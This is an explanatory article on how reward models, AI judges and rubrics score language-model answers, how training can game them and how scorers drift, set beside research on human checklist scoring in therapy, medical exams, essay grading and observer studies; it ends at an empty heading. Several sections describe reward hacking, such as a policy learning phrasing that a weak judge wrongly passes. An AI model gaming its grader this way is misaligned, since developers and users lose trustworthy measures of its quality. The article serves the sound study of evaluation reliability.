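# How AI graders are gamed and how they drift: reward models, AI judges and rubrics

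## How is an AI's answer turned into a score?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a lot of text to respond to questions and instructions. Its developers need to know how good its answers are. They can often check a sum or a piece of code with a short program that compares the result with a known one or runs tests. They cannot check medical advice, a letter of complaint or a research report this way. Human experts can grade these, but they are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use another model instead. The scores are used to rank models on public benchmarks, train new models and alert companies to problems with their products.

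A scorer is anything that turns an answer into a grade, whether a trained classifier, a language model or a person. Scorers have two recurring problems. A model in training can learn to raise its score without doing better work (gaming), and the scorer's own standard can shift over time (drift). Both problems also occur in schools and clinics, which have graded people by checklist for far longer.

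### Reward models, judges and rubrics

The reward model came first. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes its place in the training method that made ChatGPT possible. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a person's choice of the better one, and train a second model on those choices. Then they adjust the original model so that its answers score higher with the second. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, *r*, for a whole answer, and its training minimises

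$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer's number pulls ahead of the other's. Since only the difference enters, a score of 2.3 means nothing until one sets it beside the score of another answer to the same prompt. The number also comes without reasons. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, object that such models tend to latch on to length, formatting and the quirks of the people who made the choices.

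A judge is a language model prompted to grade answers. It needs no preference data of its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample prompt for rating an answer from 1 to 10 "for helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity", with step-by-step reasoning before the number. Other prompts have the judge pick the better of two answers or compare an answer with a reference answer. This is convenient, but the prompt leaves the weighting of accuracy against clarity to the judge, and a score of 7 doesn't show what was missing.

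*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output, and orders scoring schemes from coarse to fine. Holistic schemes give one overall verdict, analytic schemes give a separate score for each of several dimensions, and atomic schemes give a yes or no to each of many small propositions. Lambert prints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. Some of its items can be checked almost mechanically, such as whether there are exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period. Others, such as whether the language is engaging, are matters of taste, so grading item by item still requires judgment.

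Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics help by training a small model on medical questions, once with a judge's overall grade as the reward and once with a judge that also had a rubric for each question. The rubric version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on a medical benchmark. That figure may overstate the benefit somewhat, because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the test. A 7% relative gain on multiple-choice science questions is stronger evidence, because grading them leaves little to opinion. Oddly, the best variant gave the judge the whole rubric but still had it return a single grade from 1 to 10. Adding up separate verdicts on the rubric's items with fixed weights did slightly worse, though it shows where the points came from.

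Developers often combine scorers. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes training one language model with rule-based checks for logic and code, a reward model that compares each open-ended answer with a fixed reference, and a rubric-based judge for research reports, which marks criteria as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied.

Companies also run scorers on live products. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Of the 31 respondents with deployed systems who answered the question on evaluation, 74% relied on human checks and 52% on an AI judge. In the interviews, every team with an AI judge also kept human reviewers. Experts reviewed low-confidence cases, and some teams also sampled the high-confidence ones. The percentages are rough because the respondents came largely through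 the researchers' own networks.

The headings in its rubric determine what such a judge can report. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined the judge on their own company's ordering agent, tested with a Singapore coffee brand. The rubric had three headings: intent, brand voice and personalization. In 220 test conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug 125 times. Of those notes, 114 concerned the cart or the order confirmation, for which the rubric had no heading, and the judge recorded 113 of the 114 as brand voice faults. None of them triggered an alarm, because the company had connected the alarm to crashes and hard-coded checks but not to the judge's scores.

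### HealthBench and the arithmetic of a rubric

OpenAI's benchmark HealthBench applies the item-by-item method to 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own criteria written by physicians. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes each item as having a criterion, a point value and a record of whether the answer met the criterion. Values run from −10 to +10. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin (a blood thinner) after a missed one. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, marks the answers.

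Agnoli and colleagues put 3,611 of these questions to Google in September 2026 and graded the AI-written summaries that appear above the search results. The rubrics contained 41,180 criteria, with a median of 12 per question, and about 30% of the criteria described something to avoid. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points. Because each criterion belongs to a category, the researchers could also score accuracy (54.2%) and completeness (21.6%) separately, a difference that the overall score doesn't show.

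There is more than one way to combine the marks. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion *k*, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if it does not. An answer gets credit for the weight of each desired item it contains and each fault it avoids. Dividing by the total of all the weights, with minus signs dropped, keeps the score between 0 and 1.

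Take an invented case. A parent asks what to do about a child's fever, and the rubric has four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Holds for the answer? | Points earned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names the warning signs that call for urgent care | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Gives the paracetamol dose by weight and the daily maximum | +3 | No | 0 |
| Advises giving fluids | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Recommends aspirin for the child | −4 | No | 4 |

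The score is 11/14, or about 0.79. Now suppose the answer does give a dose by weight but leaves out the daily maximum. Under Mahmoud and colleagues' grading prompt, an item passes only if every part of it holds. If the judge wrongly passes this one item, the answer gains 3 points and scores 14/14 despite omitting a safety limit.

HealthBench uses a different rule, which Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. It adds the weights of all criteria that hold, counting faults as negative, and divides by the total of the positive weights alone. The correctly marked fever answer then scores 7/10. The difference is clearest for a blank answer, which scores 4/14 under the formula of Mahmoud and colleagues, because it recommends no aspirin, and 0 under HealthBench's. If the fever answer also recommended aspirin, it would score 7/14 under Mahmoud and colleagues'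 formula and 3/10 under HealthBench's. Scores from the two schemes are therefore not comparable in general, although they are the same when a rubric has only positive weights, as in the datasets that Mahmoud and colleagues built for training.

### From score to training

Reinforcement learning uses scores to change a model. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes several answers to the same prompt. The scorer grades each one, and the training program adjusts the policy to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely and answers like the rest less likely. This repeats over thousands of prompts. No step checks whether a grade was deserved, so training reinforces the scorer's errors as well as its correct grades.

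Most of the experiments on rubric rewards use a version called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy produces a group of answers (64 in the original work, 16 in that of Gunjal and colleagues), and each score is then restated relative to its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

A positive $A_i$ makes the answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose four answers to the fever question each deserve 11/14, but the judge wrongly gives one of them 14/14. That answer gets about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. With correct marking, all four would have tied and the policy would have learned nothing from the prompt, so everything it does learn comes from the judge's mistake. A judge that grades every answer a tenth too low has high severity, but this does no harm here because subtracting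 the group's mean removes the tenth. The harm comes from errors that favour one answer over another. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that current methods "fully TRUST" the reward signal, which nobody can guarantee to be reliable on complex tasks.

The proxy score is the score that training optimises. To check it, researchers grade the same answers with a better scorer, such as a stronger judge, a panel of judges or human experts, to get a reference score. The better scorer is usually too expensive to use in training. Plesner and colleagues put the cost of grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks at $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with the small open model Gemma 4 26B.

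Plesner and colleagues found that a training judge's agreement with the reference judges only loosely predicts how well the trained model performs. A policy trained on HealthBench under GPT OSS 20B reached 0.37 in the final evaluation. The same policy reached 0.46 under Grok 4.20, which agreed less well with the reference judges, and 0.45 under the cheap Gemma model. Very poor judges did do harm, and one left the smallest policy well below its starting score. The researchers point out that agreement on single criteria does not account for the weights or for whether competing answers end up in the right order, which is what GRPO uses. They did not test whether this explains their results.

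### Gaming and drift

Gaming means raising the proxy score without improving what the score should measure. Machine-learning papers call it reward hacking. In the fever case, a policy games the judge if it learns to word the dose in a way that passes even though the answer omits the daily maximum. The policy need not intend to deceive, since reinforcing answers that pass by luck is enough. Mahmoud and colleagues observed this kind of gaming under a weak judge. Lambert treats over-optimisation, in which training optimises an imperfect reward too far, as an ongoing risk of the whole method.

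Drift is a change over time in how a scorer grades the same work. Suppose the company that runs the judge replaces the underlying model with a more careful one, which requires answers to include the daily maximum. The same stored answers that used to get 14/14 now get 11/14. The new scores are more accurate, but anyone watching the average would conclude that the product had become worse.

Gaming happens when the AI being graded changes to suit the scorer, while drift is a change in the scorer itself. Grading old answers again will expose drift but not gaming, because a judge with a constant weakness gives the old answers the same marks as before. Detecting gaming requires a reference score on the new answers. Gaming and drift can also hide each other, as when a policy's gains from gaming offset the lower scores from a judge that has become stricter.

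### Reliability, validity and kappa

Reliability is how consistently one or more scorers grade the same work. Validity is how well the score reflects the quality it is supposed to measure. A program that gave every answer 7 out of 10 would be perfectly reliable but useless, because its scores would not depend on the quality of the answers.

The simplest measure of reliability between two scorers is percent agreement, the share of items on which their verdicts match. It flatters scorers when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

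$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if each scorer gave out verdicts at random, at its own usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agnoli and colleagues report 84% agreement and a kappa of 0.68 between human coders and a program that rated the credibility of web pages. Working backwards, chance alone would have produced about 50%. Now imagine a judge that marks 95% of criteria as met and a physician who marks 90% as met. Chance would make them agree 86% of the time, so an actual agreement of 88%, higher than in the real case, gives a kappa of only 0.14.

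Kappa does not show whether a grader is too strict or too lenient. Agnoli and colleagues used a second program to check whether cited pages supported the summaries' statements. It agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements (kappa 0.61). In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the humans found support and the program did not. The program was too strict, and the researchers treated its totals as lower bounds.

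How a criterion is written also affects reliability. In a trial of a medical AI that talks with patients over video, *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) found that narrow items written for a particular case gave more reproducible results across repeated consultations than several of the broad overall ratings. But narrow items can still be judged unreliably. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested many leading models as judges of research and coding tasks and found substantial noise in their item-by-item verdicts. Checking several items in one call saved money but lowered accuracy somewhat.

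A judge can be highly consistent and still have poor validity, as *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows. Two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each graded 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave identical scores all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.275 and 0.340 (1 would be perfect), and LLaMA graded on average 23 points too high. The humans agreed with each other almost perfectly, so noise in their ratings cannot explain the mismatch. Both judges are old and weak by the standards of 2026, and the answers came from a tiny model, so these figures are weak evidence about current judges. They do show that repeated grading tests only a judge's reliability.

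Validity is harder to establish because it requires a trustworthy standard for comparison, and even experts disagree on open questions. Agnoli and colleagues measured agreement on a sample of 3,000 physician-graded HealthBench examples using macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1 and weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, compared with 0.681 for the physicians against one another.

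## What happens when people are scored by checklist?

A psychological treatment is hard to test because it consists largely of what a therapist says and does. If patients do not improve, the treatment may not work, or the therapists may not have delivered it properly. To find out which, researchers measure fidelity, which is how closely a therapist follows the treatment's manual. They write the manual and turn it into a checklist, which serves as a rubric for grading the therapist. They then record sessions and have assessors score a sample of the recordings against a pass mark.

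### A fidelity scheme in practice

*A RCT to explore the effectiveness of supporting adherence to nebuliser medication* (Bradley, Hutchings and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of one such scheme, a programme to help adults with cystic fibrosis (an inherited disease that damages the lungs) keep using a nebuliser, which turns liquid medicine into a mist. The trial ran in 19 centres with 608 patients. In the treatment group, 32 health professionals reviewed each patient's recorded nebuliser use and helped the patient plan when to take each dose and what to do if something got in the way.

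These staff had eight days of training and took a written test. Assessors then scored them by checklist on content and quality, first with a mock patient and later in recorded sessions with real ones. The researchers set the certification mark high, at 90%, because skills commonly fade after training. Those who fell short got feedback and coaching and had up to three attempts in all before moving to one-to-one mentoring. Nine of 30 people failed their first assessment on review (follow-up) visits. Eight passed on the second attempt and the ninth on the third.

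After certification the pass mark dropped to 80%. Two assessors scored each recording separately before agreeing on a final score, and their initial scores fell on the same side of the 80% line 97% of the time. Anyone who needed reassessment got a booster training session. Site averages ranged from 79% to 97%, and only one site was below 80%. These averages weighted each score by the number of days it was in effect. For example, someone who scored 96% at certification and 84% at a check 100 days later, and then worked another 200 days, would average 88%.

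Bradley and colleagues report that scores were lower at the later checks than at certification, but that depends on which certification score one uses.

| Type of visit | First attempt at certification | Final attempt at certification | Later checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First visit | 96.0% | 96% | 94.1% |
| Review visit | 89.8% | 96.2% | 91.5% |
| Phase review (end of a treatment phase) | 92.7% | 96% | 92.7% |

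The evidence that delivery got worse is weak. The later scores are two to five points lower than those from the final attempts, but the final attempts leave out earlier failures, so some fall would follow even if nobody's skill had changed. Compared with the first attempts, scores fell only for first visits. The later checks also focused on staff who showed signs of trouble, such as making fewer plans with patients than expected, and the team picked only nine sessions at random. A change in the assessors would affect the scores in the same way as a change in the staff. The trial also can't show how much the booster sessions helped, because it had no comparison group of staff who needed one but didn't get it.

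The checklist scores cover only sessions that took place, and about a quarter of the treatment group did not get the programme's minimum set of sessions. Patients in the programme took more of their medicine than the comparison group, but their flare-ups did not fall significantly. Bradley and colleagues argue that, because fidelity was high, this result reflects the programme itself and not poor delivery. That is reasonable if the checklist includes what helps patients.

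### Do higher scores mean better results for patients?

Therapy researchers divide fidelity into adherence, which is whether the therapist does what the manual lists, and competence, which is how well the therapist does it. (Adherence here does not mean patients taking their medicine.) In the nebuliser programme, a session would satisfy an adherence item if the patient made a plan. A competent session might leave the patient with a plan tied to a daily event such as breakfast. Some adherence scales list what therapists should avoid as well as what they should do.

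*Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) pooled 36 studies that compared therapists' scores with their patients' progress, and found almost no relationship on average. The average correlation with outcome was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither differed significantly from zero. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so even the larger figure accounts for only about half of one percent of the differences in outcome. These results don't support the common assumption that fidelity benefits patients. *Assessing fidelity of cognitive behavioral therapy in rural VA clinics* (Cucciare, Curran and colleagues, 2016), for example, states that patients gain little without it.

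A newer and larger review, *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022), covered 62 studies and found somewhat better results for competence. In most of the studies, adherence had a correlation of 0.06 with outcome, which was still not significant, and competence had a correlation of 0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. But these studies ignored that several patients often share a therapist. Some therapists do better with all their patients, perhaps because they are warm or patient, and the same qualities could earn them high competence scores. In the seven studies that allowed for this, the correlation for competence was only 0.03. Those studies had just 517 patients in total, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.21, so a modest benefit remains possible. Measures that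 combined adherence and competence had a significant correlation with outcome in both kinds of study (0.15 and 0.23), but each figure is based on only three studies, and researchers defined the combination in different ways.

The type of treatment seems to matter. Power and colleagues cite a 2014 review of seven studies of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on patterns of thought and behaviour. The review found a correlation between competence and outcome of 0.24 overall and 0.38 for depression. They also report that *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019) found a small but significant correlation between adherence and outcome (0.096) in therapy for children, and no significant correlation for competence.

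Checklists can still be useful despite these weak correlations. Many of the therapists were in clinical trials, which tend to train and monitor people until nearly all score well, as the nebuliser trial did. If everyone scores above 85%, the scores cannot explain much of the difference in patients' outcomes, even if a therapist who scored 40% would do real harm. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* cites a study of CBT in which the most competent tenth of therapists had the best results and the least competent tenth the worst, although the study found no steady relation between competence and outcome. *Assessing fidelity to family-based treatment* (Couturier, Kimber and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of a parenting programme in which therapists' fidelity declined over time. Parents reported more problem behaviour in their children where fidelity declined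 fastest.

The correlations that do exist are also hard to interpret, because a cooperative patient makes it easier to run a session well. Webb and colleagues found larger correlations between competence and outcome in studies that did not control for the alliance, the working relationship between therapist and patient. Some of what assessors score as skill may instead reflect a good relationship, or a patient who would have recovered anyway.

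The pass marks have less evidence behind them than the checklists. Couturier and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how their 80% threshold relates to patients' outcomes. They had also used it in an earlier study, where only one of eight therapists reached it.

### Therapists who score themselves

Scoring recordings of therapy sessions takes expert time. *A Randomized Trial to Identify Accurate Measurement Methods for Adherence* (Becker-Haimes, Marcus and colleagues, 2022) tested three alternatives with 126 clinicians who treated young people. One group rated their own sessions by checklist, another answered interview questions with the patient's chart to hand, and the third demonstrated their methods in role-play. Compared with scores from recordings of the sessions, self-ratings and interviews both overstated adherence. Role-play gave scores comparable to those from the recordings,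 but someone still has to run and rate it.

Therapists may overestimate how much they use a technique even when they can tell which of their sessions contained more of it. *Therapist self-report reliability and accuracy in individual vs. conjoint systemic family therapy* (Marino, Porter and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 therapists' ratings of 165 sessions, recorded between 2007 and 2012, with trained observers' ratings. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when two sets of ratings match exactly, was 0.76, which is conventionally considered excellent. But the therapists overestimated their use of family-therapy techniques in sessions with one person. They were more accurate when several family members attended, perhaps because some techniques are easier to recognise then.

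Those therapists had three hours of training in the rating scale. The eight therapists in the study by Couturier and colleagues had no training in it, and their ratings agreed poorly with an expert's on 11 of 13 items. Their average scores did not differ significantly from the expert's, but a study this small could easily have missed a difference. The patients' parents gave the highest ratings, averaging at least 6.5 out of 7 on every item.

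A fidelity figure therefore means little unless the reader knows who produced it. *Digital AVATAR therapy for distressing voices in psychosis* reports on a trial in which patients spoke with a digital figure that represented the voice they heard. Average fidelity was above 92% for both versions of the treatment, against a standard of 80%. The nebuliser trial had a similar result, but in the AVATAR trial the therapists completed the checklists themselves. An expert rated their competence separately.

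### Checklists against overall judgment

Medical schools have compared checklists with overall judgments in the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. Candidates move through a series of stations, often with an actor playing the patient. At each station, an examiner can tick off items, such as whether the candidate asked about sleep, or rate the performance as a whole. Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, compared these methods at two psychiatry stations and found that overall ratings rose with expertise while checklist scores did not.

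A plausible explanation is that checklists reward thoroughness. A student who asks every standard question earns points for all of them, while an experienced doctor who recognises the problem early may skip questions whose answers would change nothing, and lose points for it. Rubrics for AI answers can have the same bias when most items reward an answer for containing something. To study how experts conduct interviews, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, filmed 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 family-practice residents (doctors still in training) and 14 family physicians, each in two 15-minute interviews with actors. They argued that examiners needed measures that accounted for experts' different style.

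The 1999 result came from just two stations in one specialty, but Wood and Pugh note that it became something of a doctrine. They examined internal-medicine residents in their first to fourth years of training, at 27 stations over three sittings. There was only one station where ratings rose with training but checklist scores did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally. This is good evidence against a general rule that checklists miss expertise, but weaker evidence about senior doctors, since all the candidates were still in training and shortcuts should be most common after years of practice.

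Other comparisons also don't show that one method is consistently better. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested 45 physicians on performing an ultrasound scan of the heart. Both methods separated levels of expertise, but the checklist was more reliable, possibly because its items used a five-point scale instead of the usual yes or no. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* instead cites growing evidence that examiners are more reliable when they rate broad areas of performance, but concludes that no single method is best.

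The strongest argument for checklists is that they make the standard explicit, so people can learn it beforehand and dispute a mark afterwards. They also catch omissions. In the nebuliser trial, one staff member failed the first-visit assessment because of missing content, language that did not fit the programme's approach and problems with the patient's plans. After coaching on those faults, the person passed at the second attempt. A single overall mark would have shown that something was wrong but not what to practise. However, *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* points out that a list of missed items often doesn't show whether the cause was a gap in knowledge, skill or reasoning.

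### When people work on the score

School tests create more pressure to raise scores, because officials may use the results to judge schools as well as pupils. If teachers concentrate on what the test happens to contain, scores can rise faster than learning, which education researchers call score inflation. Suppose a state test always presents fractions as slices of a pie. Teachers drill pupils on pie diagrams and scores go up, but the same pupils struggle when another test puts fractions on a number line. A second test that schools have had no reason to prepare for is therefore a useful check on the gains.

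Koretz and Barron (1998), in *The validity of gains in scores*, investigated the gains on Kentucky's state test. RAND, the research institute that published the study, later cited it in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* as part of the evidence that high-stakes tests can narrow the curriculum and distort scores. The cause of score inflation is in dispute. Some critics blame lax test security for the larger cases, because experiments with coaching tend to find only modest gains. Leaked questions and narrow teaching need different remedies, but both produce scores that exaggerate what pupils know.

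The testing company ETS developed e-rater, a program that scores essays by measuring features of the text, and studied its use for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) describes how writing specialists tried to mislead the program, and concludes that it might fail to grade accurately if it were the only scorer in a high-stakes exam. One weakness was repetition. A later chapter, also titled *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), reports that newer versions flag repetitive essays and send them straight to human raters.

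Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* describes a program that fills incoherent essays with the features that automated essay scorers use as stand-ins for good writing. It was meant to show that such essays could get a high score from any of several scorers. ETS researchers later reported a way for e-rater to flag these essays too, so in both cases the fix came after someone had demonstrated the trick. Such a flag protects against known tricks, but it is little evidence of how a scorer would handle ones nobody has tried yet.

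Few exam candidates would hand in pure nonsense, so evidence from real essays matters more. TOEFL Resources, a blog about English tests, quotes Perelman on GRE essays by test-takers from mainland China. On average, the e-rater program scored them more than half a point higher than human raters did, a gap of 0.60 standard deviations. According to Perelman, ETS researchers discussing this gap acknowledged that e-rater was open to coaching and gaming. Coaching is not proven to be the cause, because e-rater and human raters may also reward different styles of writing.

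### How far the comparison with a trained model goes

Like a coached candidate, a language model in training is scored on its work and changes in response. Either can get better at the items on the checklist without getting better at anything the checklist leaves out. Repetition could fool e-rater because the program relied on features that usually accompany good writing, and an AI judge that accepts a confident but incomplete answer may be making the same kind of mistake.

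A policy in training makes far more attempts than a person being assessed. Staff in the nebuliser trial had three tries at certification, and assessors later sampled only some of their sessions. Under GRPO, the training method described in the previous section, the scorer grades every answer the policy writes. With 5,000 prompts and 16 answers to each, that makes 80,000 answers in a single pass. Suppose a certain phrase wrongly raises the judge's score and turns up by chance in one answer in 10,000. A therapist would probably never stumble on anything so rare, but the policy would produce it about eight times in that pass. Training would make the phrase more likely each time the mistake raised an answer above the rest of its group.

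Pass marks also limit the pressure on people to raise their scores. A therapist who needs 80% and has 85% gains nothing from five more points. GRPO has no such stopping point, since any difference in score within a group affects the training.

Another difference is that the writers who challenged e-rater set out to mislead it, whereas a policy can game a scorer without intending to. But people's intentions can also restrain gaming. A teacher may refuse to drill pupils on the test because it would deprive them of an education, and most therapists want their patients to recover, regardless of what the checklist rewards. A reward that consists only of the rubric score contains no equivalent of these motives.

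The therapy studies are therefore a poor guide to how well a rubric will work once a model is trained against it. Their correlations come from therapists who were mainly trying to help patients, with the checklist score as a by-product. Even a criterion that correlates with good outcomes under those conditions may stop doing so once a policy learns to satisfy it directly.

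## Why do trained human raters drift?

The people who do the scoring can change too, as the assessors in the nebuliser trial may have done. Psychologists began studying this problem around 1970, when much research on changing children's behaviour relied on students who watched children and recorded what they did. The students learned a code, a list of categories such as "cry", "talk" and "hug", and practised until their records matched a standard. After that they often worked alone, and researchers assumed they stayed as accurate as they had been at the end of training.

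### Observers who think nobody is checking

Reid (1970), in *Reliability assessment of observation data*, tested that assumption by checking observers in secret. Every observer became less accurate once she believed nobody could check her work. Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence on Observer Reliability*, reported that agreement with the standard was, on average, 25 percentage points lower on the first day of secret checks than at the end of training. Inexperience may explain some of the drop, since the code had 33 categories and half the observers had trained for six hours or less.

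In *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data*, Reid and DeMaster (1972) tried the same deception in a real playroom. Two student assistants trained for three weeks to record how preschool children behaved. The researchers then told them that they would be watching different children, which would make checking impossible, but for the last 15 minutes of observation each day both watched the same child. Their agreement fell from 82% on the last day of training to 27% the next day, and it never rose above 42% over the following nine days.

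One pair of students can't show how large the fall usually is. Two other pairs, who expected checks on announced days, did better. They agreed 57% to 66% of the time on ordinary days, and 76% and 72% on the two check days. These four students also happened to attend a psychology lecture that described Reid's earlier experiment. Their agreement that day was close to the level required in training, but it dropped again the next day.

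Experience did not solve the problem. The observers in *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* (Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues, 1973) had at least three months' training and practice and used a code with only nine categories. When they knew about a check, they agreed more with the assessor they knew was checking them than with a second, unidentified one, so they were adjusting their criteria to suit the checker. When they did not know about it, they agreed much less with both assessors and recorded less disruptive behaviour than either. Inattention would produce that pattern, since distracted observers miss events more often than they invent them, but so would a narrower idea of what counts as disruptive.

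Taplin and Reid then compared three ways of checking students' work. Eighteen students coded a videotape of mothers and children, and each had to reach 70% agreement with a prepared record on two consecutive days before starting. The researchers told six of them that nobody would check their work after training, and told another six that someone would later check a random fifth of their sheets. The last six expected spot checks, which the researchers announced at the start of two of the seven sessions.

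Average agreement fell from 81% on the last day of training to 65% in the first session afterwards, and the drop did not differ significantly between the groups. In the spot-check group, agreement rose on the two announced days and fell again between them. The prospect of a random check on any sheet did not demonstrably help, but groups of six are too small to rule out a benefit.

The 16-point fall is probably somewhat exaggerated. Training ended as soon as a student had two good days in a row, and some of those days will have been lucky. The students also watched the tape in the order it was filmed, so they saw different scenes during and after training. Agreement was lower on more complex scenes (a correlation of −0.52). Neither problem explains the spot-check result, because the other two groups showed no significant rise on the spot-check days.

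Taplin and Reid called the fall "observer drift", but noted that it was abrupt and that agreement then stayed fairly stable. Tiredness or slow forgetting would have lowered agreement gradually. The observers' beliefs about being checked changed overnight, so a loss of care probably explains much of the fall. An announced check therefore measures how well raters can score when they try, and overestimates how well they score the rest of the time. Among other remedies, Taplin and Reid suggested training observers well past the required level, so that they would still be accurate enough after the expected drop.

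The trainer also mattered. Students trained by the professor in charge, who had run the first drift experiment, were less reliable than those trained by two graduate students. Taplin and Reid suspected the professor had somehow conveyed to his students that he expected them to get worse.

### Raters who drift together

When raters get less careful, they disagree more, because two inattentive people rarely miss the same things. It is harder to notice when raters change their standard together, because they still agree with each other. Raters who work side by side discuss difficult cases and decide how to handle them, and each decision becomes a small rule that other teams don't follow.

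Wildman found signs of this in a master's thesis from about 1974, *A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability*. Sixteen students worked in pairs to code disruptive behaviour in videotapes of a nursery school. Agreement averaged 70% within pairs but only 62% between pairs that had learned the code by the same method. Half the pairs had learned from a trainer whose ratings served as the standard, while the rest had worked out their own interpretation of the code. Agreement averaged 66% in both halves, but the students with a trainer recorded significantly more disruptive behaviour from the same tapes.

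Wildman also quotes a 1973 review by O'Leary and Kent, who found that groups of observers could differ enough to distort the results of an experiment if each group watched a different treatment. The differences were unstable, so researchers could not correct for them by adding a fixed amount to one group's scores.

Two raters can agree closely and both be wrong. In a hypothetical case, they watch 100 recorded sessions and mark whether a behaviour occurs. By the agreed standard, it occurs in 40. But both raters have gradually come to accept weaker examples, and each now marks it as present in 60.

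| Number of sessions | Standard | Rater A | Rater B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 18 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 38 | No | No | No |

The raters agree with each other on 96 sessions, but each matches the standard on only 80. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is still 0.92 between the raters, which looks excellent, but only 0.62 between either rater and the standard. If the raters had scored correctly at the start of a study and drifted by the end, a treatment that did nothing would seem to have raised the behaviour from 40% of sessions to 60%.

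*What is in a Score?* (White, 2025) compared raters' scores for classroom teaching with master scores, which serve as the correct answers. Some of the raters' error did not show up in the usual analyses of agreement, and most of it was systematic. Averaging over more raters reduces random error but leaves any error that the raters share.

### How far do scores move in large programmes?

The early experiments lasted days or weeks and involved a few students. *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores* (Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey, 2014) used scores for 458 middle-school teachers, from the same project that White later reanalysed, to separate changes in the teaching from changes in the raters. Over nearly two years of scoring, the raters grew further apart in severity, so practice alone evidently doesn't bring raters to a common standard.

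Results from state testing are more reassuring. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises research on a test used in several American states from 2016 to 2018. The company's researchers compared raters' marks with experts' marks on the same answers. Raters' severity was fairly stable in mathematics and rose slightly for short answers in English. They became slightly harsher on some essay traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on a pupil's final score was less than one point, on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points.

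These findings are compatible because Casabianca and colleagues studied individual raters, while the testing study measured how much drift remained in pupils' final scores. A final score combines many questions, so one rater's harshness may offset another's leniency, and a rise on one essay trait may offset a fall on another. NCIEA's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) adds that rater error has little effect on a test with only a few written answers and more on a test with many. A teacher rated on a few observed lessons has much less protection from rater error.

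The result also comes from a company whose business is scoring tests, and from a programme that gave its raters expert-scored answers to mark throughout. It shows how little drift can matter under close supervision, but people who grade AI outputs may not work under similar conditions. According to *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026), developers rarely treat such ratings as measurements that can contain systematic error, even though they use them to train and assess models.

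### How testing programmes hold a standard

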